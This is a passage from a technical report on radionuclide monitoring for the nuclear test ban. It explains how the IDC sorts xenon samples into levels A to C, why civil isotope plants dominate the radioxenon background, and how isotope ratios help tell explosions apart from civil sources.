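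Some relevant isotopes regularly reach the stations from hospitals, isotope plants and other civil sources. PNNL reviewed 18 years of particle data and found iodine-131 and iodine-133 the most troublesome, but did not consider these detections frequent enough to be a major problem for verification. Doctors use iodine-131 to treat thyroid disease, and isotope plants release both. From 2012 to 2020, the network recorded iodine-131 in 1,234 of about 194,000 particle samples, or 0.6%. Forty-five stations detected it at least once, but it was a significant background at only about five.

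PNNL was more concerned about a steep rise in detections after 2016. It could not tell whether the rise came from a change in the air or in the IDC's calculations. The IDC revised its software several times between 2015 and 2017, but Gheddou and colleagues describe changes meant to remove false detections, which should have lowered the count. PNNL mainly recommended keeping the calculations stable, because otherwise a trend in the results can't be taken as evidence of a change in the atmosphere.

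False identifications differ from nuisance detections in that the reported isotope is not in the sample, but they can also change its level. Gheddou and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 samples from 2014 and found about 33,500 false identifications by the software. About 5,000 of these were of technetium-99m, the isotope hospitals use most for medical scans. Technetium-99m emits a gamma ray at 140.5 keV, which in a weak signal is hard to distinguish from the 139.7 keV gamma ray of germanium-75m. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays create germanium-75m from the germanium in the detector itself.

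The same neutrons also produce germanium-71m, whose peak at 198 keV is about as large as the one from germanium-75m. The software now attributes the 140 keV peak to the detector if it is no more than 1.1 times the size of the 198 keV peak. This removed about 85% of the false technetium reports. Analysts still had to judge 597 spectra, and they confirmed technetium-99m in only 22. Of these, 18 came from one Argentine station and four from one Russian station.

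The software's test for silver-106m had a similar fault. It looked for the isotope at 511.9 keV, very close to a peak that appears in almost every gamma spectrum. The IDC moved the search to a different gamma ray and did the same for six other isotopes, which cut their false reports by about 93%.

Such corrections made the automatic levels much more reliable. The automatic level matched the reviewed level for only about 40% of particle and xenon samples combined in 2014, but for about 80% by 2017. The older automatic levels are therefore a poor basis for statistics, so the figures below use reviewed results unless otherwise noted.

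National centres repeat some of the sorting. In 2023 the Belgian centre, NDC.be, reviewed 463 particle spectra with detections that the IDC had flagged. It dismissed most as irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest.

### Levels A, B and C for xenon

Xenon needs a different scheme because there are only four isotopes and none of them is part of the ordinary natural background. The IDC began assigning xenon levels in August 2012, according to Nikkinen (2013), who worked on the system at the CTBTO. The rule has three steps:

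1. If the sample fails the minimum quality checks, it gets no level.
2. If no xenon isotope is above its decision threshold, the sample is Level A.
3. If at least one isotope is above its decision threshold, the software compares each detected concentration with the abnormal threshold for that isotope at that station. If any concentration is higher, the sample is Level C. Otherwise it is Level B.

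Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues (2017), in *Updated Worldwide Background of CTBT-Relevant Xenon Isotopes*, give the formula:

abnormal threshold = median + 3 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

The software takes the station's results for one isotope over the past 365 days, or fewer if less data is available, and sorts them from lowest to highest. The median is the value in the middle. A quarter of the results lie below the lower quartile, *Q*₁, and a quarter lie above the upper quartile, *Q*₃. The difference between the quartiles measures how much the station's background normally varies.

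The factor of 3 keeps the number of Level C samples small. If the limit were *Q*₃, a quarter of the samples from a busy station would always be above it. Quartiles are also useful because a few enormous readings hardly affect them. If 99 of 100 samples contain 0.5 mBq/m³ and one contains 100, both quartiles are still 0.5, while the average about triples.

The rule seems to have stayed the same since it came into use. *Capability to detect and categorise real and hypothetical atmospheric concentrations of radioxenon* (Postelt, 2012), a thesis written partly at the CTBTO, uses the same formula, factor and period. Liu and colleagues still described a threshold of this kind in 2024.

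Postelt adds an exception for xenon-131m. A sample with an unusual amount of only this isotope stays at Level B, because xenon-131m is weaker evidence of an explosion than the other three isotopes and is more likely to be left over from an earlier sample.

### One reading at two stations

Two hypothetical stations both measure 2.0 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 on the same day. One is often downwind of an isotope plant, and the other rarely detects anything.

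| | Busy station | Quiet station |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, *Q*₁ | 0.3 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upper quartile, *Q*₃ | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Abnormal threshold | 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.9 | 0 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Level of a 2.0 mBq/m³ reading | B | C |

The reading is ordinary at the busy station and nearly seven times the threshold at the quiet one.

The quiet station's threshold is low because Postelt builds the history from all samples of the previous year, including those without a detection. If only detections counted, what is normal for a station with four faint detections a year would be determined by those four alone.

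The threshold also depends on the value assigned to samples without a detection. If that value is zero, then at a station where fewer than a quarter of samples contain the isotope, the median, both quartiles and the threshold would all be zero. Every detection would then be Level C, including the false detections that chance produces in about 5% of clean samples. Because three isotopes can each trigger Level C, up to 14% of samples from a perfectly clean station could be assigned to it.

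The other option is to use the small measured value, which scatters around zero. If the scatter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the quartiles lie 0.67σ either side of zero and the abnormal threshold is about 4σ. The decision threshold is only about 1.6σ, so nearly all chance detections would fall between the two thresholds and be Level B. The IDC's results fit this option better, since some regions have no Level C samples. But analysts also delete doubtful detections during review, which would also reduce the number of Level C samples.

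### How often each level occurs

Gheddou and Kalinowski report the levels of more than 80,000 reviewed spectra from 25 certified xenon systems between September 2012 and August 2018. Level A accounted for 52%, Level B for 43% and Level C for 4%, while the remaining 1% had no level. The shares were almost the same in the 2017 survey by Gheddou and colleagues, which covered just over 50,000 spectra up to May of that year.

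Four percent is about 3,200 samples. Gheddou and Kalinowski describe this as roughly one a day and consider it a substantial number for verification, though dividing the total by the length of the period gives about three every two days.

The share of samples in Level C ranges from 0% to 15% depending on the region, and the share with any radioxenon varies much more. At Schauinsland in Germany, between 40% and 66% of samples have contained radioxenon. The stations on Easter Island and Tristan da Cunha, both more than 3,500 kilometres from any known industrial source, can go a year or longer without detecting xenon-133. Gheddou and Kalinowski also list the stations in Cameroon, Tahiti and Panama as clean.

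A single plant can account for most of a station's detections. The station at Charlottesville, Virginia, detected xenon-133 in 56% of its samples during three years when the isotope plant at Chalk River, Canada, was operating. In 2020–2022, after the plant had stopped production, it detected xenon-133 in 11% of samples, compared with 25% at the station in Takasaki, Japan.

The detection rate depends on which isotopes are counted. In 2014, 32.4% of 10,662 samples from 23 stations contained xenon-133 above the decision threshold. Levels B and C contain 47% of samples, but they include samples with any of the four isotopes. False detections of the other three may explain much of the difference. If each of the three were falsely detected in 5% of samples, the share with at least one detection would rise from 32% to 42%.

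### What the xenon levels miss

On a typical day at the busy invented station, the air already contains 0.5 mBq/m³, so a plume from a test would have to add more than 2.4 mBq/m³ to reach Level C. At the quiet one, just over 0.3 mBq/m³ would be enough. Other things being equal, a test would have to leak about eight times as much gas to reach Level C at the busy station. This is a realistic problem. Gheddou and Kalinowski warn that xenon from an explosion may arrive at concentrations no higher than those from an isotope plant.

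Jakarta is an extreme case. The CTBTO ran a mobile xenon system there, close to an isotope plant, from December 2012 to August 2013 and recorded xenon concentrations of up to 10,000 mBq/m³. The samples typically contained all four isotopes. Gheddou and colleagues use the campaign as an example of a place where a small release from another source would be hard to detect. A later campaign in Manado, also in Indonesia, had found nothing significant by 2017.

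The threshold also adjusts slowly to changes in the background. If xenon from a new plant starts appearing in 40% of the samples at a quiet station, it takes seven or eight months to reach a quarter of the past year's samples. Until then, the upper quartile barely moves and nearly every plume is Level C. The quartile then rises and similar plumes start to become Level B, even though the plant has not changed.

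When a plant closes, the threshold is slow to fall. At the Charlottesville detection rates, and assuming detections are spread evenly over the year, more than a quarter of the samples in the one-year record would still contain xenon-133 for about eight months after the closure. During that time the threshold would be too high for the cleaner air, and a faint plume from a test could be classed as typical. The IDC's reports also give statistics for the past 30 days to help with such changes, but these do not affect the sample's level.

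Irregular production complicates categorization even when no plant opens or closes. Ely, Cooper and colleagues (2013) point out in another PNNL report, *Advanced Spectral Analysis for Radioxenon Project*, that isotope plants may work in batches and that the wind carries only some of their plumes to a station. The station's record then consists of many low values and a few isolated peaks. Each peak looks abnormal by itself, even though a few a year are normal for that station.

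As a result, a Level C rating is very weak evidence that a sample came from a test. North Korea tested four times between September 2012 and August 2018. The scheme did flag the three Takasaki samples that analysts have linked to the 2013 test as Level C. But about 3,200 samples reached Level C in those six years, and even if several more came from the tests, well over 99% must have had another cause.

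### Schemes the IDC did not adopt

The three-level scheme was a compromise that took more than ten years to settle. Working Group B, the committee in which member states deal with verification, first favoured three levels in 2001, but the CTBTO postponed the choice until there was more research and experience. *Different options for noble gas categorization schemes* (Kalinowski, 2010), written while the choice was still open, describes three kinds of evidence that a scheme could use: a station's own history, the ratios between isotopes, and weather models that show whether air from a known civil source could have reached the station. Working Group B confirmed its preference for three levels in 2011. The levels use only the station's history, and the isotope ratios appear beside them as screening flags.

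The main alternative scheme had five levels, like the particle scheme. Its first three were the same as A, B and C. A sample rose to Level 4 if one of two isotope ratios was above a set limit and to Level 5 if both were. Postelt tested this scheme on 25,726 spectra collected from 21 stations between June 2007 and June 2010. About a fifth failed the quality conditions and got no level. The table compares the rest with the IDC's later results.

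| | Level A or 1 | Level B or 2 | Level C or 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2012–2018, reviewed | 52% | 43% | 4% | not used | not used |
| Postelt's trial, 2007–2010, automatic | 34.8% | 58.4% | 6.6% | 60 samples | 1 sample |

The last two columns show the benefit of sorting. Three years of data produced only 61 samples in the top two levels, and an analyst took an hour to review them and narrow them to one. Level 3 contained 1,366 samples, so an analyst with little time would do better to start with the 61.

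But a short list is useful only if real nuclear tests end up on it, and the absence of false alarms doesn't show that they would. Postelt warns that the fixed limits used in the trial could screen out explosions, especially when the gas takes days to reach a station. A test that missed the top two levels would be placed among the Level 2 and Level 3 samples, where analysts might now pay it less attention. Working Group B, however, rejected the five-level scheme because of its complexity.

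Other proposals still used the station's history, but differently. Postelt suggests comparing a sample with only the past 90 days, or with the past 45 days and the 45 days that followed the same date a year earlier. The first option would respond faster when a plant opens or closes, while the second would allow for seasonal winds. Both contain about a quarter as many samples as a full year, so the quartiles would be less certain, particularly at a station that had been out of service for part of the time.

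In *Radioxenon categorisation schemes based on statistical parameters*, Schoeppner (2015) proposed levels that depend on the standard deviation of each station's record. The record could include simulated concentrations from weather models as well as measurements, which would help at a new station with less than a year of data. But large releases strongly affect a standard deviation. In the earlier example with 99 samples at 0.5 mBq/m³ and one at 100, the high sample leaves the quartiles unchanged but raises the standard deviation from zero to about 10. One big release from a plant could therefore hide smaller signals for as long as it stayed in the record.

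Ely and colleagues considered treating a detection as normal if the station had recorded the same isotope in the same amount before. This would leave very few abnormal samples, but they acknowledge that it could also class some samples that need a closer look as normal. At a station like Charlottesville, the largest plume ever received from Chalk River would remain the upper limit for normal detections long after the plant had closed.

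Their other suggestion was to start from the number of samples that people can examine. If a team can study five to ten radionuclide events a day in detail, for example, the limit for the whole network would be set to produce no more than that. This approach openly treats levels as a way to ration analysts' time. But it would also make the meaning of "abnormal" depend on staffing, and a week with many plant releases could keep a faint but important sample off the list.

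The 25 systems in the 2012–2018 survey produced fewer Level C samples than such a team could handle, but that may change as faster equipment spreads. If all 40 planned xenon stations took a sample every six hours and 4% were Level C, there would be more than six Level C xenon samples a day, in addition to any particle filters that needed review.

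## Where civil radioactive xenon comes from

The IDC's levels show whether a station has recorded an unusual amount of xenon, but not what released it. Most civil radioxenon comes from about a dozen plants that make molybdenum-99 for hospitals. In 2014 these plants released roughly 90 times as much xenon-133 as all the world's power reactors, although the reactors produced far more of it.

### How plants make molybdenum-99

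Molybdenum-99 is used in medicine because it decays into technetium-99m. A doctor injects a drug labelled with technetium, and a camera outside the body records the gamma rays to show where the drug has gone. The images can show, for example, which parts of the heart receive too little blood. ANSTO, the Australian nuclear organisation that runs an isotope plant in Sydney, estimates that technetium-99m is used in about 40 million procedures a year worldwide.

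Technetium-99m has a half-life of six hours, so hospitals cannot store it. They buy molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours, and draw off the technetium as it forms. Even the molybdenum is nearly gone after two weeks, so the plants must produce it all year.

Production starts when operators put a target, a small piece of uranium in a metal casing, into a research reactor. Neutrons split the uranium, and about 6% of the splits yield an atom of molybdenum-99. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background*, give the usual irradiation time as five to seven days. The half-life of molybdenum-99 explains this choice. As the isotope builds up, more of it decays each hour, so the amount approaches a ceiling, reaching 72% of it after five days and 83% after seven. A second week would raise the amount only to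 97%.

Nearly seven in every hundred fissions lead to xenon-133, so making molybdenum-99 this way always produces xenon too. The xenon stays trapped in the solid target until operators dissolve the target in acid or alkali to extract the molybdenum. The gas then comes out of the liquid, passes through whatever treatment system the plant has and leaves through the chimney. Smaller releases can follow, because iodine-133 in the solution keeps decaying into xenon-133 and more gas may escape when operators set the liquid waste in cement.

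Letting the target stand before dissolving it would reduce the xenon, but too much of the product, molybdenum-99, would decay. In five days the target would lose 72% of its molybdenum-99 and less than half of its xenon-133. Plants therefore dissolve targets as soon as they can, while the xenon's isotope mix still resembles that of an explosion.

### From suspecting reactors to finding the isotope plants

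The network's designers knew very little about the xenon already in the air, according to *Measurements of Worldwide Radioxenon Backgrounds*. Early measurements in the northeastern United States and Europe showed that xenon-133 was persistently present in the air, despite its short half-life. This contradicted the belief of some specialists in the 1990s that releases from nuclear facilities mattered only close to the source (Bowyer, 2020, *A Review of Global Radioxenon Background Research and Issues*).

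Power reactors were an obvious possible source, since there were hundreds of them and many published their emissions. *Preparation of a Global Radioxenon Emission Inventory* (Kalinowski, Erickson and Gugle, 2005) set out to explain the xenon that stations routinely recorded. Part of the work examined eight characteristics of power reactors. Four were associated with high releases, including the reactor's design power and the thickness of the metal casing around the fuel.

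Weather models had also begun to point to more distant sources, and researchers suspected isotope plants. By 2008, Riechmann and Kalinowski's *Implications of Xe-emissions from medical isotope production* had attributed most of the network's detections to a few such plants.

By 2009, newer equipment with shorter sampling times had shown that regions with nuclear facilities had a radioxenon background of a few mBq/m³, with short spikes of up to a few hundred that normal operation of power reactors could not generally explain. Saey (2009) made the fullest early case for isotope plants as the source, in *The influence of radiopharmaceutical isotope production on the global radioxenon background*. Saey combined several years of measurements with weather models and traced most detections to regular batch releases from a very small number of these plants. Some of the releases were several orders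 of magnitude larger than those from power plants.

Researchers also took equipment to places the network did not cover. Saey, Ringbom and colleagues (2013) describe measurements in Belgium, Germany, Kuwait, Thailand and South Africa, which supported the view that a few large sources contribute much of the background. They also found xenon-131m that came from iodine-131, without any fresh fission. Bowyer lists further campaigns in Russia, South Korea, South Asia, the South Pacific and western Africa. Stations sometimes detected xenon-135 alone, probably after a reactor started up. This happened more often than researchers had expected in regions with many reactors.

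### What happened when the plants stopped

Matching a plume to a plant with a weather model is uncertain because several sources may lie upwind. Stronger evidence came in 2008, when an incident halted molybdenum production at the Institute for Radioelements in Fleurus, Belgium, from 25 August to 2 December. The institute was then the world's third-largest producer. Other large producers in Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa also had shutdowns during this period.

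Saey, Auer and colleagues (2010), in *Influence on the radioxenon background during the temporary suspension of operations*, report what happened to the average concentration of xenon-133 at two European stations:

| Station | Normal average (mBq/m³) | Average during the shutdowns (mBq/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Schauinsland, Germany | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Stockholm, Sweden | 2.0 | 1.05 |

An earlier paper, *Monitoring of reported sudden emission rate changes of major radioxenon emitters* (Saey, Auer and colleagues, 2009), reports a larger fall at Schauinsland, from 4.8 to 0.87 mBq/m³. It compares three autumn months with an average over four and a half years, so some of the difference may come from seasonal winds. Several plants were also idle at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from these averages how much each normally contributed.

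Europe's many power reactors can explain the remaining 1 mBq/m³. Isotope plants release almost all the radioactive xenon in the world, but a weak source nearby can affect a station as much as a strong one far away.

Until late 2008, the station in Melbourne, Australia, had recorded no radioactive xenon from isotope production. The plant at Lucas Heights in Sydney, 700 kilometres away, then began test production, and the station measured up to 6.2 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 during eight test runs. This start-up provides clearer evidence than the European shutdowns, because only one plant changed and the air had previously contained almost no radioactive xenon.

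### Chalk River, 2003 to 2017

Hoffman and Berg studied the largest producer of the time, at Chalk River in Ontario. Its reactor and its isotope production did not always stop together, so they could compare three situations:

| Situation at Chalk River | Dates |
|---|---|
| Reactor and isotope production both running | 22 July 2003 to 31 October 2016, apart from the shutdowns below |
| Both stopped | 23 November to 16 December 2007, and 31 May 2009 to 18 August 2010 |
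| Reactor running without isotope production | 31 October 2016 to 18 February 2017 |

The analysis left out March to August 2011 because of the Fukushima accident and allowed two weeks after each change for old xenon to clear or new xenon to build up. The data came from nine stations: Yellowknife, St. John's and Resolute Bay in Canada, Ashland and Charlottesville in the United States, Schauinsland, Stockholm, Spitsbergen and Ulaanbaatar.

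At the North American stations, concentrations were typically higher and more variable while Chalk River was making isotopes. In Europe, xenon-133 rose while Chalk River was completely shut down. Hoffman and Berg suggest that Fleurus was producing more to make up for the lost supply. Measurements in the Fleurus chimney give this some support, with releases about 10% higher in a month when Chalk River made no isotopes than in a month when it did. But two months are a small sample, and a 10% difference could easily be ordinary variation.

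This fits the 2008 results. The European xenon background fell when several large producers stopped in overlapping periods, but rose when only the Canadian producer stopped. Patients still need scans when a plant closes, so other plants make up production and some of the xenon emissions move to another region.

Across all nine stations, the median concentration hardly changed when Chalk River stopped making isotopes but kept its reactor running. Hoffman and Berg attribute this partly to higher production elsewhere and partly to the reactor's own releases. But the median is a poor measure of the change. Isotope plants send out separate plumes, and if these affect fewer than half the samples, removing them can leave the median almost unchanged. At Charlottesville, which is closer to the plant, detections fell steeply after production ended. The comparison is also limited because the period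 without isotope production covered less than four months of one winter, while the normal period covered 13 years.

The Arctic results are harder to explain because the median at Resolute Bay rose after Chalk River stopped production. Hoffman and Berg suggest that Arctic air, which mixes slowly with air farther south, may collect xenon from many sources over a long time. However, they had few samples and had not tested the idea with a weather model. Baré, Bourgouin and colleagues (2019) have since used such models to identify the North American measurements affected by Chalk River.

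### The main plants and their releases

Published estimates for individual plants vary greatly in quality. The table gives xenon-133 releases in trillions of becquerels a year. The Chalk River figure is a 2010 estimate that Kalinowski, Tayyebi and colleagues (2021) cite in *Global Radioxenon Emission Inventory from Nuclear Research Reactors*. The other figures come from *Estimates of Radioxenon Released from Southern Hemisphere Medical isotope Production Facilities* (Eslinger, Friese and colleagues, 2014).

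| Plant | Xenon-133 per year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pelindaba, South Africa | 12,000–25,000 | Station data and a weather model |
| Chalk River, Canada (production ended in 2016) | about 15,000 | Station data and a weather model |
| Lucas Heights, Australia | about 680 | Two years of the plant's own release data |
| Serpong, Indonesia | 61–360 | Station data and a weather model |

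Eslinger and colleagues started from the known Australian releases, calculated how much the gas would thin out on its way to three stations, and then looked for the releases from the other plants that best explained the measurements. The method could not determine the output of the Argentine plant at Ezeiza, because changing the estimate for that plant barely changed the fit.

The Indonesian plant is the weakest of the four, yet the mobile system in Jakarta recorded its extreme concentrations near this plant. A plant with at most 3% of Pelindaba's output can therefore be the main source of radioactive xenon in its own region's air.

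A more recent study, *Assessment of the influence of radioxenon releases from radiopharmaceutical isotope production*, used measurements from Melbourne and a Brazilian station to set upper limits on daily releases from all the southern plants. It found that the Indonesian plant was releasing xenon constantly. It also describes Pelindaba as probably the world's strongest source, but the one whose strength is least certain. This combination makes explosion monitoring harder, because analysts cannot reliably subtract a plume when the estimate of its source may be wrong by a factor of two.

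Even so, *Comparison of Xe-133 activity concentration background in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres*, which covers four stations in each hemisphere from 2014 to 2024, reports more than twice as much xenon-133 in the north. The choice of stations affects this result. The northern four include Schauinsland, 380 kilometres from Fleurus, while the southern four include three stations across an ocean from Pelindaba, one in Chile and two in Australia.

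*Global radioxenon emission inventory for 2014* (Kalinowski, 2020) lists 13 isotope facilities. Besides the plants already mentioned, they include sites at Dimitrovgrad and Obninsk in Russia, Chengdu in China and Islamabad in Pakistan. An earlier inventory included only seven facilities, but adding the other six barely changed the world total of about 42,000 trillion becquerels. If the separate estimates are right, Chalk River and Pelindaba alone account for between two-thirds and nearly all of that total.

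Chalk River's reactor closed in 2018. Without its share, the 2014 total would be about 27,000 trillion becquerels. But other producers have taken over some of its business, and world production of molybdenum-99 grew by about 1.5% a year between 2015 and 2018, according to Bowyer. The 2014 inventory is therefore a poor guide to any single plant's current output.

A high-emitting isotope plant can release more radioactive xenon in a day than some underground nuclear tests released in total. Bowyer puts releases from isotope plants at between 0.001 trillion and 10 trillion becquerels a day, and known releases from underground explosions at between less than 0.001 trillion and 1,000 trillion becquerels per explosion. Chalk River's estimated annual release averages about 41 trillion becquerels a day, well above Bowyer's range for isotope plants.

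### Why hundreds of power reactors release less

Kalinowski, Tayyebi and colleagues bring together the 2014 totals for isotope plants and power plants, again in trillions of becquerels:

| Isotope | Isotope plants | Power plants | Isotope plants' release as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 42,000 | 450 | 93 |
| Xenon-133m | 1,400 | 18 | 78 |
| Xenon-135 | 2,200 | 210 | 10 |
| Xenon-131m | 54 | 38 | 1.4 |

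Other sources give different multiples. Saey and colleagues put all radioxenon from isotope plants at about 15 times that from power plants in 2010. *Source Term Analysis of Xenon* (2021) gives a factor of about ten and cites *Setting the baseline for estimated background observations at IMS systems*, an inventory by Gueibe, Kalinowski and colleagues (2017). But the inventory's figures for xenon-133 give a factor of more than 60. The factor of 93 uses better data for power plants and is the best of these estimates for xenon-133 in 2014.

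A large power reactor, producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, contains about 6 million trillion becquerels of xenon-133 in steady operation, some 400 times what Chalk River released in a year. Power reactors release little xenon because their fuel stays sealed in metal tubes for more than a year, and nearly all the xenon decays there. Many plants also hold the gas that does escape from the fuel until much of it has decayed. Isotope plants, by contrast, break open their targets within days, when the targets contain the most xenon.

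Some gas still escapes from power reactors, mainly through tiny cracks in the fuel tubes. *Global Radioxenon Emission Inventory from Nuclear Power Plants* (Kalinowski and Tatlisu, 2021) collects the reported 2014 releases of 227 of the 390 reactors then operating. Annual releases from individual sites differed by a factor of about 100,000. The LaSalle site in Illinois released two-thirds of the xenon-133 from American power plants. Because a crack can raise a reactor's release by several orders of magnitude, its release in one year is a poor predictor of its release in the next.

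The world total for power plants is probably still too high, because Kalinowski and Tatlisu used an older average for reactors without reports. When they checked the older estimates against actual reports, the estimates were 3.5 times too high for the United States and 2.5 times too high for the European Union. The four South Korean plants reported total noble gas releases of about half the older estimate for their xenon-133 alone.

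Power plants do matter for faint detections. In *Influence of Small-Scale Radioxenon Sources on the Background Levels*, Schoeppner, Kalinowski and Kusmierczyk-Michulec (2017) simulated concentrations at Schauinsland in November and December 2013. With Fleurus as the only source, 23% of the simulated values were within a factor of five of the measurements. Adding Europe's power plants raised this to 69%. The high peaks hardly changed, since they came from Fleurus, but the simulation now accounted for most of the low readings.

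### Research reactors and hospitals

Estimates of radioactive xenon releases from research reactors conflict. Kalinowski's inventory estimates that all research reactors together release about as much as one nuclear power plant, and that the strongest emitter releases 0.14 trillion becquerels of xenon-133 a year. Hoffman and Berg attribute 1–5% of Chalk River's total emissions to its reactor. Kalinowski, Tayyebi and colleagues convert that share to 150–750 trillion becquerels a year, which could exceed the combined releases of all the world's nuclear power plants.

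The inventory may have included Chalk River's reactor as part of the isotope plant, but the reactor would still be an extreme exception. The High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee, which has a much stronger neutron flux, has a median release of about 0.2 trillion becquerels of xenon-133 a year. Hoffman and Berg inferred their figure from distant stations, which also receive xenon from elsewhere, so it may be too high.

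Research reactors can still interfere with measurements at an individual station. Their operators often start and stop them, open irradiated capsules and change experiments, and each of these actions can release a puff of radioactive xenon. At Ottawa, a monitoring system recorded xenon-135 more often and in larger amounts after Chalk River stopped making isotopes.

Hospitals release xenon in two ways. Some patients inhale xenon-133 so that doctors can see how air moves through their lungs, and then exhale it. Chalk River used to supply the gas for the American company Lantheus, and Fleurus began to replace Chalk River as the supplier in 2016 (Imaging Technology News, 2016). Hospitals also use iodine-131, and about 1% of its decays produce xenon-131m.

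A dose of xenon-133 for a lung scan is typically a few hundred million becquerels, about as much as the median nuclear power plant in Europe or the United States releases in a day. A monitoring station near a busy hospital could therefore detect the hospital's xenon. Worldwide, however, hospitals release much less xenon-133 than isotope plants. Matching the plants' releases would take about 100 million lung scans a year at 400 million becquerels each, more than twice the number of all technetium procedures.

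The remaining civil sources seem to be minor. Reprocessing plants handle fuel that has usually cooled for years, so hardly any xenon-133 is left. Kalinowski's *Updated global radioxenon emission inventory from all types of nuclear facilities* (2023) added estimates for these plants and for spallation sources, which produce neutrons by firing protons at heavy metal. The accidents at Chornobyl and Fukushima each released more than 10¹⁸ becquerels of radioactive xenon, but it decayed within months.

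### Constant rates and real chimneys

Most inventories give one annual total per plant. To simulate a station's readings, modellers often divide that total by 365 and assume the same release every day. The French national data centre, for instance, automated a worldwide simulation that assumed constant releases from all known major sources, as Generoso, Achim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Use of STAX data in global-scale simulation of 133Xe atmospheric background*.

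Xenon releases from isotope plants vary with production. Chalk River typically dissolved targets two or three times a week, and each batch released a separate plume. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues used chimney measurements from another plant to calculate an average hourly profile of releases on working days in *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*. When production there paused, the discharge declined at about the rate of radioactive decay, which suggests that xenon already in the plant was still leaking out.

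Power plants differ in when they release xenon. Friese, Petts and colleagues, in *Radioxenon emissions from nuclear power plants and medical isotope production facilities*, found no detectable xenon in the chimneys of two power plants during typical steady operation. The plants released xenon during particular activities at the reactor. One power plant in the study of hourly profiles released 16 puffs of xenon in 27 months.

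In *Creating time pattern models of radioxenon releases from nuclear facilities* (2025), Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues compare the constant release rates assumed for four unnamed facilities with measurements from their chimneys. The 95th percentile is the rate that the measurements exceed 5% of the time. All figures are for xenon-133, in billions of becquerels a day.

| Facility | Assumed constant rate | Measured mean | Measured 95th percentile |
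|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope plant 1 | 2,360 | 80 | 2,470 |
| Isotope plant 2 | 1,520 | 1,370 | 10,800 |
| Power plant 1 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Power plant 2 | 11,000 | 0.02 | 2,780 |

For isotope plant 2, the assumed release rate is only 11% above the measured mean, but 5% of the time the actual rate was at least seven times the assumed one. An inventory can therefore have the right annual total and still be badly wrong for the day the plant released a particular plume.

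Because 5% of readings are at or above the 95th percentile, their ordinary average must be at least a twentieth of that percentile. Only the mean for isotope plant 2 meets this condition, so the other three cannot be ordinary averages of the same readings. They may be averages of logarithms, which give little weight to large puffs. In the table, the assumed rate for isotope plant 1 appears to be 29 times too high, but if the 95th percentile is correct, it is at most about 19 times too high.

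The assumed rate for power plant 2 looks like a mistake in the units. At 11,000 billion becquerels a day, this one plant would release about nine times as much in a year as the 2014 inventory gives for all power plants together. The number would make sense as an annual total, which would lower the daily rate to about 30 billion becquerels.

Constant emission rates work reasonably well for long averages at stations with a high background. Gueibe and colleagues used them to estimate xenon-133 concentrations for 2014 and got the right order of magnitude at most stations. The agreement was much worse for individual samples, which analysts have to explain after a suspicious detection. In tests by Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues, simulations that used chimney measurements taken every one to six hours generally matched the stations' readings better than simulations that used a constant rate.

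## Telling an explosion from an isotope plant by isotope ratios

Chimney measurements can match a plume to a plant, but an analyst often has only the sample. The best clue to its source is the proportions of the four xenon isotopes, which depend mainly on how long fission went on and how long ago it stopped. Fission lasts about a millionth of a second in an explosion, about a week in an isotope plant's target and a year or more in the fuel of a power reactor. The proportions separate explosions from power reactors well, but separating them from isotope plants is harder. Measurements presented in 2025 suggest that a plant's gas usually differs from a bomb's if the sample contains xenon-131m, although researchers long believed that the two could look exactly alike.

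### Why the mixtures differ

In a reactor running at steady power, each isotope builds up towards a ceiling, as molybdenum-99 does. Its activity after a time *T* is

*A* = *F* × *y* × (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

*F* is the number of fissions per second, *y* is the fission yield (the share of fissions that lead to the isotope), and λ is the decay constant. After a long run the bracket reaches 1, and the activity depends only on the yield. After a very short run, of which an explosion is the extreme case, the bracket is roughly λ*T*, which favours short-lived isotopes because their λ is large.

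Most xenon atoms form when iodine decays, so the xenon ratios also depend on the half-lives of the iodine isotopes. Iodine-135 has a half-life of 6.6 hours. Iodine-133, which produces both xenon-133 and xenon-133m, has a half-life of 20.8 hours, and iodine-131, which produces xenon-131m, has one of eight days. Much of the later work on ratios builds on *Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources* (Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues, 2010), which puts the direct yield of xenon-131m at no more than one atom per 100 million fissions. Nearly all xenon-131m therefore forms later, when iodine-131 decays.

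Adding the iodine step to the formula gives these results for a six-day irradiation:

| Isotope | Activity after six days, as a share of its long-run level |
|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | nearly 100% |
| Xenon-133m | 76% |
| Xenon-133 | 46% |
| Xenon-131m | 7% |

After six days, xenon-133m/xenon-131m is therefore about 11 times as high as after a long run. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) proposes that at plants that dissolve irradiated uranium, the ratios could be used to confirm that an operator is really making medical isotopes.

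Xenon from a target irradiated for a week is harder to distinguish from the xenon an explosion produces in an instant. In the table below, the explosion figures come from a simulation of uranium-235 by Liu and colleagues, and the target figures come from Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues.

| Source | Xe-133m/Xe-131m | Xe-133/Xe-131m | Xe-133m/Xe-133 | Xe-135/Xe-133 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, after 1 day | 155 | 2,410 | 0.0645 | 7.94 |
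| Explosion, after 2 days | 118 | 2,250 | 0.0525 | 1.29 |
| Explosion, after 5 days | 55.9 | 1,840 | 0.0303 | 0.009 |
| Explosion, after 10 days | 13.3 | 1,240 | 0.0108 | practically 0 |
| Explosion, after 20 days | 1.26 | 634 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| Target, 5 days in reactor, 2 days' decay | 36 | 890 | 0.04 | not given |
| Target, 10 days in reactor, 5 days' decay | 6 | 330 | 0.02 | not given |

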